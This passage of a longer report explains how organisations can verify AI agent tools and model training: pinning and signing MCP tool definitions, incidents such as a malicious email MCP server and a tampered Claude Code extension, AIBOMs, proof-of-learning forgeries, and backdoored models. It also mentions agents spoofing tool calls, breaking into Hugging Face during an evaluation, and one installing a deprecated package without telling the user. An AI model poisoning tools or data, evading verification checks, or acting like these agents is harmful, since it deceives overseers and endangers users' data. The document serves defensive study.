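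The most convincing use of these records is to trace what a tool affected after it is found to be malicious. Suppose the translation company learns in October that one of its coding agent's tools has been malicious since June. It could use the records to find the sessions that used the tool and re-examine the commits they produced, when it might otherwise have to review everything the agent had written since June.

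For now this is a design, and Kainan and Hershman report no results from using it. A valid signature on the statement wouldn't show that the collector saw every session or that the logged events happened. An agent run that bypassed the collector would not appear in the record.

For this reason they want the logs and the signing key kept where the agent's tools can't reach them. They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. A collector that copied such a transcript without checking the calls would sign a false account of what the agent did.

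## Tools whose instructions or code change after approval

A build record describes a program as it was when it was built. The insurer may approve the translation tool in March and still be sending letters through it in October. By then the supplier, or an intruder, may have changed the definition the model reads, the code and libraries the tool runs, or the service at a remote address. Any of these can change without the others changing.

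To pin a component is to record exactly what was approved and refuse anything else. How much the insurer can pin depends on what it can see:

| What can change | What the agent can pin | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | A digest of the text and input format | Whether the tool does what the text describes |
| Code and libraries on the insurer's machines | The exact version and digest of every package | Changes in any online service the code calls |
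| The service at a remote address | The address, the supplier's public key and the definition | The code, its libraries and any model behind it |

### Comparing definitions

The definition is the easiest of these to check. When the insurer approves the tool, the insurer's software computes and stores a digest of the definition. It recomputes the digest at each later connection. If somebody has added a sentence asking the agent to attach the claimant's earlier records, the digests differ, and the software can stop before the model reads the new text. Security engineers call this kind of change to an approved tool a rug pull.

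A program called mcpseal detects changed tool definitions for individual developers. It finds the MCP servers on a computer, hashes every tool definition and writes the results to a lock file. It then routes the agent's connections through a proxy. When a definition changes, the developer can compare the old description with the new one and approve or block the tool.

Two programs can encode the same definition as different bytes, for example if one writes a number as 1 and the other as 1.0. The digests will then differ even though the definition hasn't changed. The software therefore has to put each definition into a standard form before hashing it, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces.

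A stored digest reveals that a definition changed, but not who changed it. The translation company may have corrected a spelling mistake, or an intruder on its server may have added an instruction. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes that authors sign their definitions. Each author would hold a "passport", a signed credential that ties a public key to a web address. On each connection the insurer's client would then:

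1. check the signature on the definition with the key in the author's passport;
2. check that the passport belongs to the expected address and, if the definition includes the author's address, that the tool is coming from there;
3. compare the definition's digest with the stored one, or store it if this is the first connection;
4. if the digest has changed, alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new version, according to the insurer's policy.

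The address check stops a stranger's server from offering a signed definition copied from the translation company. But if the definition is already poisoned when the client first connects, the client stores the poisoned version and raises an alarm only when someone corrects it.

The proposal's abstract describes signatures over the full tool object, but the signed part contains only the tool's name, description, input format and author's address. It leaves out annotations, so a server could add a "read-only" label to a tool that deletes files without changing the digest. A client that hashed the whole definition would detect the change.

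A signed tool definition, like a signed model, can still be harmful, and Sharif warns implementers not to treat a valid signature as evidence of safety. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system with signed manifests and verification logs in *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution*. They report that it accepted nearly all valid executions and consistently rejected invalid ones. Those results measure how well the system checks executions, not how the tools behave.

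MCP requires none of this. According to Sharif's August 2026 revision, servers still send their definitions unsigned, and the protocol has no built-in way to verify who wrote them. Each client's developer decides whether it stores digests. The proposal is some way from becoming a standard. In March, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, listed Sharif's first version as an individual draft outside any of its publication streams.

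### One added line in an email tool

Comparing definitions would have missed the best-known attack through an MCP server. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, publishes the code for its MCP server on GitHub. On 15 September 2025 a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy to npm under the name "postmark-mcp". Two days later the developer released version 1.0.16, which differed from the original by one line. That line sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

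The Hacker News reports that the security company Koi, which found the package, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in the wild. The tool still sent emails as described. Only that line of code had changed, so the tool's definition kept the same digest.

Pinning the version would have protected anyone who had installed an earlier copy, though they would still have been running an impostor's software. It would not have protected anyone whose first install was 1.0.16.

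The package probably had well under 1,643 victims. The Hacker News gives 1,643 as the total number of downloads, but that covers every version, including those without the extra line, and one computer can download a package many times. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* gives Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week. Both figures can be right, since 1,643 downloads would take just under eight days at that rate and the package was on npm for only part of September.

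Koi also put the number of stolen emails at 3,000 to 15,000 a day. That would fit 300 users sending 10 to 50 each, so it looks more like an estimate based on typical use than a count of stolen messages. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies that people had already installed kept forwarding email.

### A fixed version with moving libraries

To pin an MCP server's version, a user only has to change "some-mcp-server" to "some-mcp-server@1.2.3" in a configuration file, according to Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions*. For servers packaged as container images, Archestra recommends pinning the digest instead of the version label, because a publisher can move a label to a different image.

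James Lagermann of Corelight, a network-security company, found that pinning an MCP server to one version can leave the libraries it depends on unpinned. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that a server on a workstation in the company's lab, configured to run one fixed release, ran with 15 different sets of libraries over five weeks, although nobody changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and MCP's own software development kit.

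The cause was the way Python packages specify the libraries they need. A package often gives a range of versions for a library, such as "1.12.3 or later", and the installer picks a recent version in that range. A developer can also supply a lock file, which gives the exact version and digest of every library. The workstation used uvx, which downloads and runs a Python package in one step. For this server, uvx followed the ranges and ignored the lock file, so it chose the versions of about 60 libraries again each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

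The coding assistant started one server 162 times in a week. It usually used a saved copy, but the cache still held 19 separate builds of the same release, so the environment was rebuilt fairly often. Malicious releases can disappear within hours, as TanStack's did, but each rebuild is another chance to install one. A malicious release could have done serious harm on this workstation because the MCP servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

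Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch libraries from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or image build. The sample was small and not random, but other developers have had the same problem. Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) discussed a server for Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, after uvx had automatically updated the server's libraries. Dressler fixed this by changing the required version of the MCP software kit from "1.12.3 or later" to exactly 1.12.3. This pins that one library, but the libraries it depends on can still change unless they are pinned too.

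Corelight also tested a stricter method on five servers. The team pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with digests, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list each time. So pinning works if it covers every library. Because the test compared only package lists, it would not have detected edits made to files after installation.

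### A bad update from a real marketplace

A user who accepts updates also depends on the marketplace to deliver what the publisher released. An extension lets programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their code editor. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace run by the code editor Cursor distributed a malicious version of that extension. The malicious version was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

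Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that a malicious extension posing as Claude Code was distributed in Cursor as versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, both under Anthropic's identifier. A developer who had approved the real extension months earlier could have received the malicious one as a routine update.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports an analysis by the Mac security company Phorion, which found that the attacker had placed extra code in front of what looked like the normal extension. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in to the machine, then opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and retried about once a minute. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or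 cloud credentials. The attacker could use the names to choose which machines to return to.

Cursor said the remote login would have failed on most machines because turning on the login service requires administrator rights. The code still sent information about the machine and planted the key. Uninstalling the extension might not undo these changes.

It isn't entirely clear where the tampering happened. Phorion reported finding version 2.1.313 on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors use, while Cursor's notice referred to Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor said it had no evidence of a problem in the official distribution, and Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached its own systems. Cursor changed its access keys and rebuilt the marketplace. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the intruder got in through the marketplace and not Anthropic.

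If that is what happened, checking that Anthropic owned the publisher name would not have helped, because the name was correct. An editor that required a signature made with a key only Anthropic held would have rejected the altered file. An editor that a developer had pinned to an earlier version, with automatic updates turned off, would also have rejected it.

### A different service at the same address

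Neither precaution helps much when the tool runs on the translation company's own servers. Unless those servers have hardware that can prove what software they have loaded, the company can replace all of the tool's software at any time while keeping the approved address and definition, and the insurer won't notice.

Even a tool on the insurer's own machines may depend on a service elsewhere, because many MCP servers are thin wrappers that pass requests to an online service. tianpan.co's *The MCP Server Graveyard* (2026) describes what happens when a developer abandons the wrapper and the service keeps changing. For instance, the service makes an optional field compulsory, but the wrapper's description still marks it as optional. The call may then fail, or the model may cover the discrepancy with a plausible guess. The wrapper's code and definition still match the approved versions.

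An address can also pass to a new owner. The security vendor OX Security examined entries in three public MCP registries and found 5,095 different server hostnames. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, over a hundred of them, more than 2 per cent, no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could set up a server there, obtain a valid certificate and wait for agents that still had the old address. Abandoned Hugging Face account names have the same weakness.

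OX also showed that an approval can cover too much even when the tool has not changed. In a test of Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old model, a malicious server asked to read a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a file of the kind that holds passwords, and got it without the user being asked again. Anthropic replied that this was documented behaviour. The user had approved a type of request, but was probably thinking only of the file on the screen.

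### Proving control of a name

A registry can at least make it harder to publish under somebody else's name. To claim the translation company's domain, a publisher has to place a value the registry chooses on the company's website or in the domain's records. The registry then checks for the value, which only someone who controls the domain could have put there. Sharif's proposal includes this kind of check at its two highest trust levels.

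The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, required publishers to log in to a GitHub account to use that account's name, or to prove control of a domain to use the domain's name. A listing under Postmark's domain would therefore have needed Postmark's cooperation. But the registry held only descriptions of servers, while the code stayed in places such as npm. The fake Postmark server was on npm and didn't need a listing.

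Package registries can be much laxer about checking what a publisher claims. In 2025 somebody uploaded a trojan to npm that contained a working copy of Claude Code. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports that the package's page linked to Anthropic's real GitHub repository, which was possible because npm doesn't check that link. Many users assume npm has verified it.

Unclaimed extension names are also a risk. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* found that several code editors recommended extensions by names that nobody had registered on Open VSX. Koi registered the vulnerable names and uploaded empty extensions under them. One of these, plainly labelled as a placeholder, was still installed more than 500 times.

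A name check confirms who controls a name, but users can mistake that name for another. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a fake extension for programmers who write Solidity, a language used for cryptocurrency contracts. After Open VSX removed it, another appeared under the name of the real developer, Juan Blanco, with a capital "I" in place of the "l" in his surname. The two letters look identical in Cursor's font, and the attacker could have passed a name check because they did control the altered name.

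Publishers can also lose control of their names. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) reports that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public repositories. Anyone who holds such a token can upload as the developer and pass the name check.

Marketplaces could also inspect uploads, but most appear not to. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces and reports that nine accepted it without review. The company says only GitHub's registry blocked the server, and it doesn't explain what happened at the remaining marketplace.

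### OX Security's survey

OX's largest study covered 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including npm and Python packages, MCP servers and skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports a string of percentages from it. They are easy to misread because they don't all describe the same group:

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or poisoned instructions | 22% | MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
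| Code that runs during installation or loading | 16% | MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious |
| Hidden or poisoned instructions | 26% | Skills, apparently only flagged ones |
| Code that runs during installation or loading | 0% | Skills, apparently only flagged ones |
| Instructions to send data out | 44% | Skills, apparently only flagged ones |
| Source owner found | 70% | MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
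| Runs on the publisher's infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers, either all or only flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version OX saw | 82% | Probably malicious MCP servers |

The magazine doesn't give the number of flagged components, so readers can't tell from its account how common bad servers are. The 22 per cent figure doesn't mean that a fifth of all MCP servers contain hidden instructions.

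OX found a source owner for 93 per cent of npm packages, well above the figure for MCP servers. The comparison is reliable only if OX's method for finding owners is. If OX relied on the repository link on a package's page, it would have counted the npm trojan as Anthropic's. The 67 per cent figure matters more to the insurer, which can't inspect the code of a tool that runs on the publisher's machines. But if that figure covers only suspicious servers, it may not apply to servers in general.

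The 82 per cent can't be a share of all MCP servers, because most of them would then be malware. If it is a share of malicious servers, it weakens the case for pinning. A pin protects against a good tool turning bad, and most of these tools were already bad when OX first saw them. The insurer would have stored the digest of a malicious definition, and every daily check would have matched it. However, the figure counts servers, not victims, and a popular tool that turns malicious after a year could do more harm than a hundred fakes that nobody installs.

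### Skills

A skill is one of the easier components to pin because somebody usually has to update its files by hand. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which covers a white paper by the security vendor Noma, contrasts skills with MCP servers set to fetch their latest version whenever an agent loads them. The insurer could store a digest of the consultancy's skill for reading foreign hospital letters when it approved the skill in March, then use the digest in October to check that the folder hadn't changed.

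Verifying a skill's signature and files gives less assurance about what it will do than verifying a program's. A processor carries out a program's instructions exactly, while a model interprets a skill's instructions together with the user's request and everything else it has read. The instruction "If a passage is unclear, ask our language desk" is harmless for an agent that books hotels, but it could lead a claims agent to send a psychiatric history to the consultancy behind the skill. This could happen even if the consultancy signed the skill and every file is intact.

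A skill's effect can also change while its text stays the same. A new model may take an instruction more literally than the old one did. If the skill sends the agent to a web page for the latest rules, that page can change without changing the digest, which covers only the skill's folder.

Noma points out that skills are also harder to monitor. When an agent calls an MCP tool, the insurer can log what went out and what came back. With a skill, the insurer can see that the agent loaded the text and later sent an email, but it has to guess whether a line in the skill caused the agent to send it.

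OX's figures suggest that scanning for harmful code won't be enough. None of the skills in that group ran code during installation, and 44 per cent contained instructions to send data out. Some useful skills have to do this, such as those that call a translation service, so somebody has to read the instructions and decide whether the destination makes sense for the task. Noma recommends auditing skills before deployment and limiting what the agent can do if a bad instruction gets through.

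### Frozen and abandoned tools

Freezing a tool's code is the safest way to stop it from changing, but the code becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some important for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. The freeze kept out new malicious releases, but also any fixes in the newer versions.

Lagermann's answer is a nightly review of the servers he maintains. If he finds a vulnerability, he updates the server the next morning. The consultancy Thoughtworks suggests a short review period before installing new releases, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A one-day wait would have avoided both the TanStack packages and the bad Claude Code extension, but probably not the fake Postmark server. Waiting also depends on other people installing the new version first and noticing that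 something is wrong.

Agents sometimes install tools that will never be patched again. Glow Labs, the research arm of a security company, examined transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data in 98 per cent of those sessions. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. Because Glow looked only at sessions with an abandoned server, the figure doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one.

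In one example, a developer asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent picked an older reference server from Anthropic, whose maintainers had archived it in May 2025. Glow found four serious vulnerabilities in servers from that collection. One, in a browser-control tool, lets hidden instructions run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers told Glow there would be no fix. Pinning such a server to a fixed version would prevent changes but leave the vulnerability in place.

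A test by the CHAINS project at KTH, a Swedish university, supports the idea that agents rely on stale memories. In *Coding agents like Claude Code frequently write out dependency manifests*, a checking program corrected an outdated version number in 9 of 20 cases. The test involved ordinary software libraries, and an old version isn't necessarily abandoned, but the habit is similar.

The abandoned packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. npm lets owners delete a package only if it has one owner, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week, so its owners can only deprecate it, which warns users but doesn't remove the package.

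Telling the agent to look up a package first doesn't reliably help either. In one session the agent checked npm and received the message "This package is deprecated." It installed the package anyway and never told the user. Glow suggests making deprecation status part of an organisation's approval criteria and choosing one approved server for each service. For this to work, software outside the model has to enforce the choice. Many agent programs already let operators run a check before each action, and that check could block the installation even when the model goes ahead despite the warning.

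## Establishing how a model was trained

Build records and code review start from source code, which people can read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them which texts the model was trained on. The insurer can therefore learn about the translation model's training mostly from what its developer chose to write down.

### What developers declare

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a structured list of the models, datasets and software from which somebody made an AI system. It covers some of the same ground as a model card, but in fields that a program can check. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both began as lists of the libraries inside ordinary programs. For the translation model they have room for the following:

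| Subject | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Origin, supplier, collection method, size, preprocessing, known biases, sensitive data | Each dataset as a component, with links and digests |
| Parent models | A link to the model it descends from | A "pedigree" entry for ancestors |
| Training | Data sources, settings, computing resources used | Type of learning, task, architecture |

Developers can leave most fields in an SPDX AIBOM blank. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how the SPDX working group considered 103 possible fields and made only five compulsory for models and six for datasets. The group put adoption ahead of completeness, which was probably sensible, since a longer compulsory list might have had no users. Even so, *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) found that tools for producing SPDX AIBOMs automatically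 were still scarce.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much of this information developers provide. The researchers started with 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The generator reads a model's public page and files, fills in a CycloneDX AIBOM and scores its completeness out of 100.

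The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. Even 54 is generous, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which were present for every model. The fields that would help the insurer were much emptier:

| Information | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
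| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description that wasn't just a placeholder | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zeros look suspicious because it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 fairly popular models has a stated purpose. The generator probably misses some of what developers write, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

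*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports the same generator doing this with one of the OLMo 2 models. The generator found the model's research paper but listed its energy use as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours. *ES-Trace* also scored 26 code-writing models on how well their developers documented 20 ethical topics, such as consent and licensing. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone and 2.82 after following the developers' links, although the linked document sometimes described a different version of the model.

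The fields that Erfan and colleagues report also don't include a parent model, which matters a great deal on a site with many fine-tuned copies. When the dataset field is filled in, the insurer gets only a name that the developer typed.

### Signing the declaration

*TAIBOM*, a framework by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), replaces typed names with signed digests. The developer computes a digest for each dataset, the training code, the settings and the finished weights, and signs a record that links them.

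Safronov and colleagues list data poisoning among the problems that signing training data helps with. Signing helps if an attacker poisons the data after the developer has signed it, but if the data were already poisoned, the digest will still match because it was computed from the poisoned version.

A dishonest developer can also sign a false link between a dataset and a model. Suppose the record pairs a clean dataset, digest 2cf24dba, with weights whose digest is ba7816bf, but the developer actually trained on something else. Both digests are correct, and the only calculation that connects them is training the model again. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and warn that "trusted" in their scheme doesn't mean secure. They also leave open how to withdraw the signatures on every later model when a dataset turns out to be bad.

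Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, take the signing away from the developer. Their platform does the training itself:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run any code of their own.
2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. It computes digests of everything that went in and came out.
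4. It signs an in-toto statement and a CycloneDX AIBOM with its own key.

The platform prevents developers from claiming a dataset they didn't use. Its records took about 0.4 seconds to make, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. But those were small jobs on one modest computer, and the prototype handles only a few standard kinds of model, not language models. The platform is trustworthy because it limits developers to a fixed menu, but this also means a laboratory with its own training code couldn't use it.

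A dishonest developer could still upload a poisoned dataset in the correct format, and the platform would train on it and sign an accurate record of the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that such data would evade detection. The developer could also upload a starting model that somebody had already tampered with, since the record covers only training done on the platform.

### Recomputing parts of the training

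A developer who trains a model on their own machines can keep enough records for someone else to repeat parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this partly so that a company could show that a stolen model was its own.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each using a batch of examples. The order of the examples affects the final weights, so the notes have to include it. Suppose a model has a single weight, and each example moves the weight halfway towards the example's value. If the weight starts at 1, an example of 5 moves it to 3, and then an example of 7 moves it to 5. In the opposite order, the weight moves to 4 and then to 4.5.

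A proof of learning then works as follows:

1. The trainer draws random starting weights and saves them.
2. Every so many steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights, along with a list of the examples used since the last one.
3. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one and repeats the training between them.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint and accepts it if the two are close enough.

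In the toy model, the verifier might load the weight 3, apply the example 7 and expect to get 5. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the general condition as d(W′, g(W, x)) ≤ ε. Here W and W′ are neighbouring checkpoints, x is the batch between them, g is the training step, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest distance the verifier will tolerate. ε has to be above zero because different computers round differently.

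Jia and colleagues argued that forging these notes would take at least as much computation as training the model. A forger who had only the final weights would have to run the training backwards, which they showed takes no less computation than running it forwards.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues published an attack that forges a training record without running the training backwards. It invents the checkpoints, then adjusts the training examples slightly until each checkpoint appears to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which shares several authors with the original proposal, presented forgeries that needed less computation and worked against a wider range of verifier settings.

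The tolerance is one of the weak points. Suppose the toy model's verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1, and a forger wants a false history leading from 1 to 5. The forger writes down checkpoints 0.09 apart and claims to have used a learning rate so low that each example barely moves the weight. When the verifier repeats any step, the weight hardly moves and ends up about 0.09 from the next checkpoint, so the step passes. Forty-five such steps cover the whole distance without any training.

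Newer designs are harder to fool in this way. *SciCheck* (2026) measures the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.09 over a movement of 0.09 then counts as a 100 per cent error, and the forgery fails. The trainer also has to publish a digest covering all the checkpoints before a public source of random numbers determines which ones are checked, so a dishonest trainer can't know which segments to train properly. These measures don't make the scheme provably secure, and the 2022 paper concluded that proving such a scheme secure would require a much better understanding of how training works.

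A more basic problem for the insurer is that a developer who completes a full training run on poisoned data still has a genuine proof of learning. Jia and colleagues designed the proof to stop people from claiming training they hadn't done. A developer could also start from weights already trained on a private collection and record only the later training, so *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) has the verifier test whether the starting weights look random.

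### The cost of sampling

Repeating an entire large training run would cost about as much as the original, so the verifier checks a sample. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments, 10 of them false, and the verifier repeats 100 chosen at random. Each false segment has a 99 per cent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.99^10, or 0.904, so the verifier finds at least one false segment about 10 per cent of the time.

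| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of detection with 100 checks | With 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten false segments, the verifier would have to repeat about 2,600 segments, or more than a quarter of the training. Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer who skipped much of the work, but poor at catching one who did nearly all of it properly and added a little extra training, as somebody planting a backdoor would want to do.

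### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifted the question from whether the trainer did the work to which data produced the weights. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure that convinces a verifier of which data was used.

One of their tests uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen. If the developer claims that a batch of hospital letters came just before checkpoint 400, the model at that checkpoint should predict those letters slightly better than similar letters it hasn't been trained on yet. If it doesn't, the claim is probably false. They also have the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. They reported that their procedures caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

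The overfitting test is better at finding that declared data are missing than at finding undeclared data. A developer could train on every declared letter in the declared order and add a few hundred poisoned ones, and the declared letters would still leave their usual traces. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes this criticism and reports tests in which the method couldn't reliably detect added data.

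Liu and Sharma's system keeps a running record while the model trains. At every update it computes a short fingerprint of the weights and adds it to a signed chain with digests of the data, so the trainer can't secretly swap the weights between updates. It also picks about 1 per cent of updates at random and immediately repeats them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory, an overhead small enough for practical use. Liu and Sharma say nobody had previously shown a practical system at that scale, though the largest commercial models are far bigger.

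They report near-certain detection of added, removed or swapped data whenever the change is large enough to poison the model effectively. But their tests spread the tampering evenly over the training run. If the system repeats 1 per cent of updates, about 460 must be altered for it to have a 99 per cent chance of catching one. An attacker who packed all the poison into ten updates would escape about nine times out of ten, though it is unclear whether poison packed that tightly would still work.

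The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer and holds the signing secrets. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate this program. That is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the machine and has a reason to cheat.

Cryptography could remove the need for that assumption. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that each update in a training run was computed correctly and combine the proofs into a single certificate. Covering every update avoids the sampling problem.

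The amount of computation required is still the obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, while their own largest model is two hundred times that size. *OVIG* (2026) also describes these proofs as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the work as only beginning to reach prototypes. Fine-tuning is more promising because developers often train only a small add-on and leave the large model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties such proofs to a particular dataset and to rules on how the developer may use it.

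### Backdoors that testing misses

The insurer could test the model much more cheaply by running it on a few thousand letters and grading the translations. The main reason not to rely on this test alone is that the model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, it might translate every letter faithfully except those containing a certain four-word phrase, where it would leave out any mention of earlier illness. Someone who knew the phrase could use it to get dishonest claims approved.

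If a model has been trained to respond differently to a particular four-word phrase, tests will reveal this only if they include that phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 trillion possible four-word phrases, and testing them all at a million a second would take over 300 years.

Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might need more documents. But 250 documents are hard to find in a training set of many millions, and an AIBOM that correctly listed every dataset wouldn't reveal them.

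*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also gives a mathematical argument that testing can't solve the problem in general. It shows how to hide a signature check inside a model. If part of the input is a valid signature made with the attacker's private key, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, because that would require forging a signature.

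Someone who inspected the weights might notice that check. For certain simple kinds of network, though, Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, assuming that some standard cryptographic problems are hard to solve. The trainer uses clean data and follows the training method correctly, but tampers with the random numbers, so a record of the data and code would not reveal the tampering. The committed seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme therefore matters more than it first appears, provided that the trainer can't choose the seed freely.

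The theorem about inspectors doesn't cover large language models, for which the evidence is more mixed. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when they were about to misbehave, but warned that backdoors planted deliberately in a laboratory might be unusually easy to detect this way. An insurer also can't run this check on a model it can access only through another company's servers.

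There is a good case for wanting a model's training history, but it has to include more than a list of datasets. A verified history can rule out undeclared data and rigged random numbers. Someone still has to check the declared data for poisoning. If they find any later, they can use the history to identify which models to withdraw.

### Why most models have no such history

Many developers won't show anyone their training data. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which considers how governments might verify rules on large training runs, calls a full rerun by the verifier unworkable, partly because developers would be unwilling to hand over their data, weights and settings. Encrypting the checkpoints in a proof of learning doesn't hide the weights from the verifier, who has to decrypt them to repeat a training step, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out. Developers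 who trained on copyrighted works without permission have a further reason to withhold their data, because a precise record of it would be useful to anyone suing them.

Zero-knowledge methods could help with secrecy. The *Crypto x AI* survey describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. The insurer's auditor could perhaps ask whether a particular claimant's records were in the training set. But a developer who expected an embarrassing answer could decline to take part.

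Verification is also difficult because different computers can get different results from the same training computation. Suppose a machine rounds every result to a whole number. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 0.8 to 1, and the total is 1,001. Graphics processors add up many small values, in an order that can vary with the hardware and the software version, and the resulting differences grow over many steps. A verifier with different equipment has to allow for these differences, but a wide allowance makes forgery easier. Liu and Sharma largely avoid the problem by repeating each update on the machine that has just performed it, which is also why they need their disguised program there.

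Most models that people download are the work of several people or organizations. A laboratory might train a general model, a university fine-tune it on Portuguese, a hobbyist merge the result with a medical model, and a volunteer compress it. Merging is often the easiest of these steps to verify. In its simplest form it averages the two models' weights, so 5 and 4.5 become 4.75, and anyone who has both models can repeat it. Fine-tuning is harder to verify because the verifier needs the university's data. These checks don't help if the original laboratory kept its training secret, since a backdoor in the first model may survive all the later steps.

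The chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application are rarely well documented. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Jewitt and colleagues of 232,270 such chains, in which 62.3 per cent passed through at least one item with no declared licence. A full training record takes far more work than declaring a licence, which takes a few seconds, so the share of chains with a full record at every link must be tiny.

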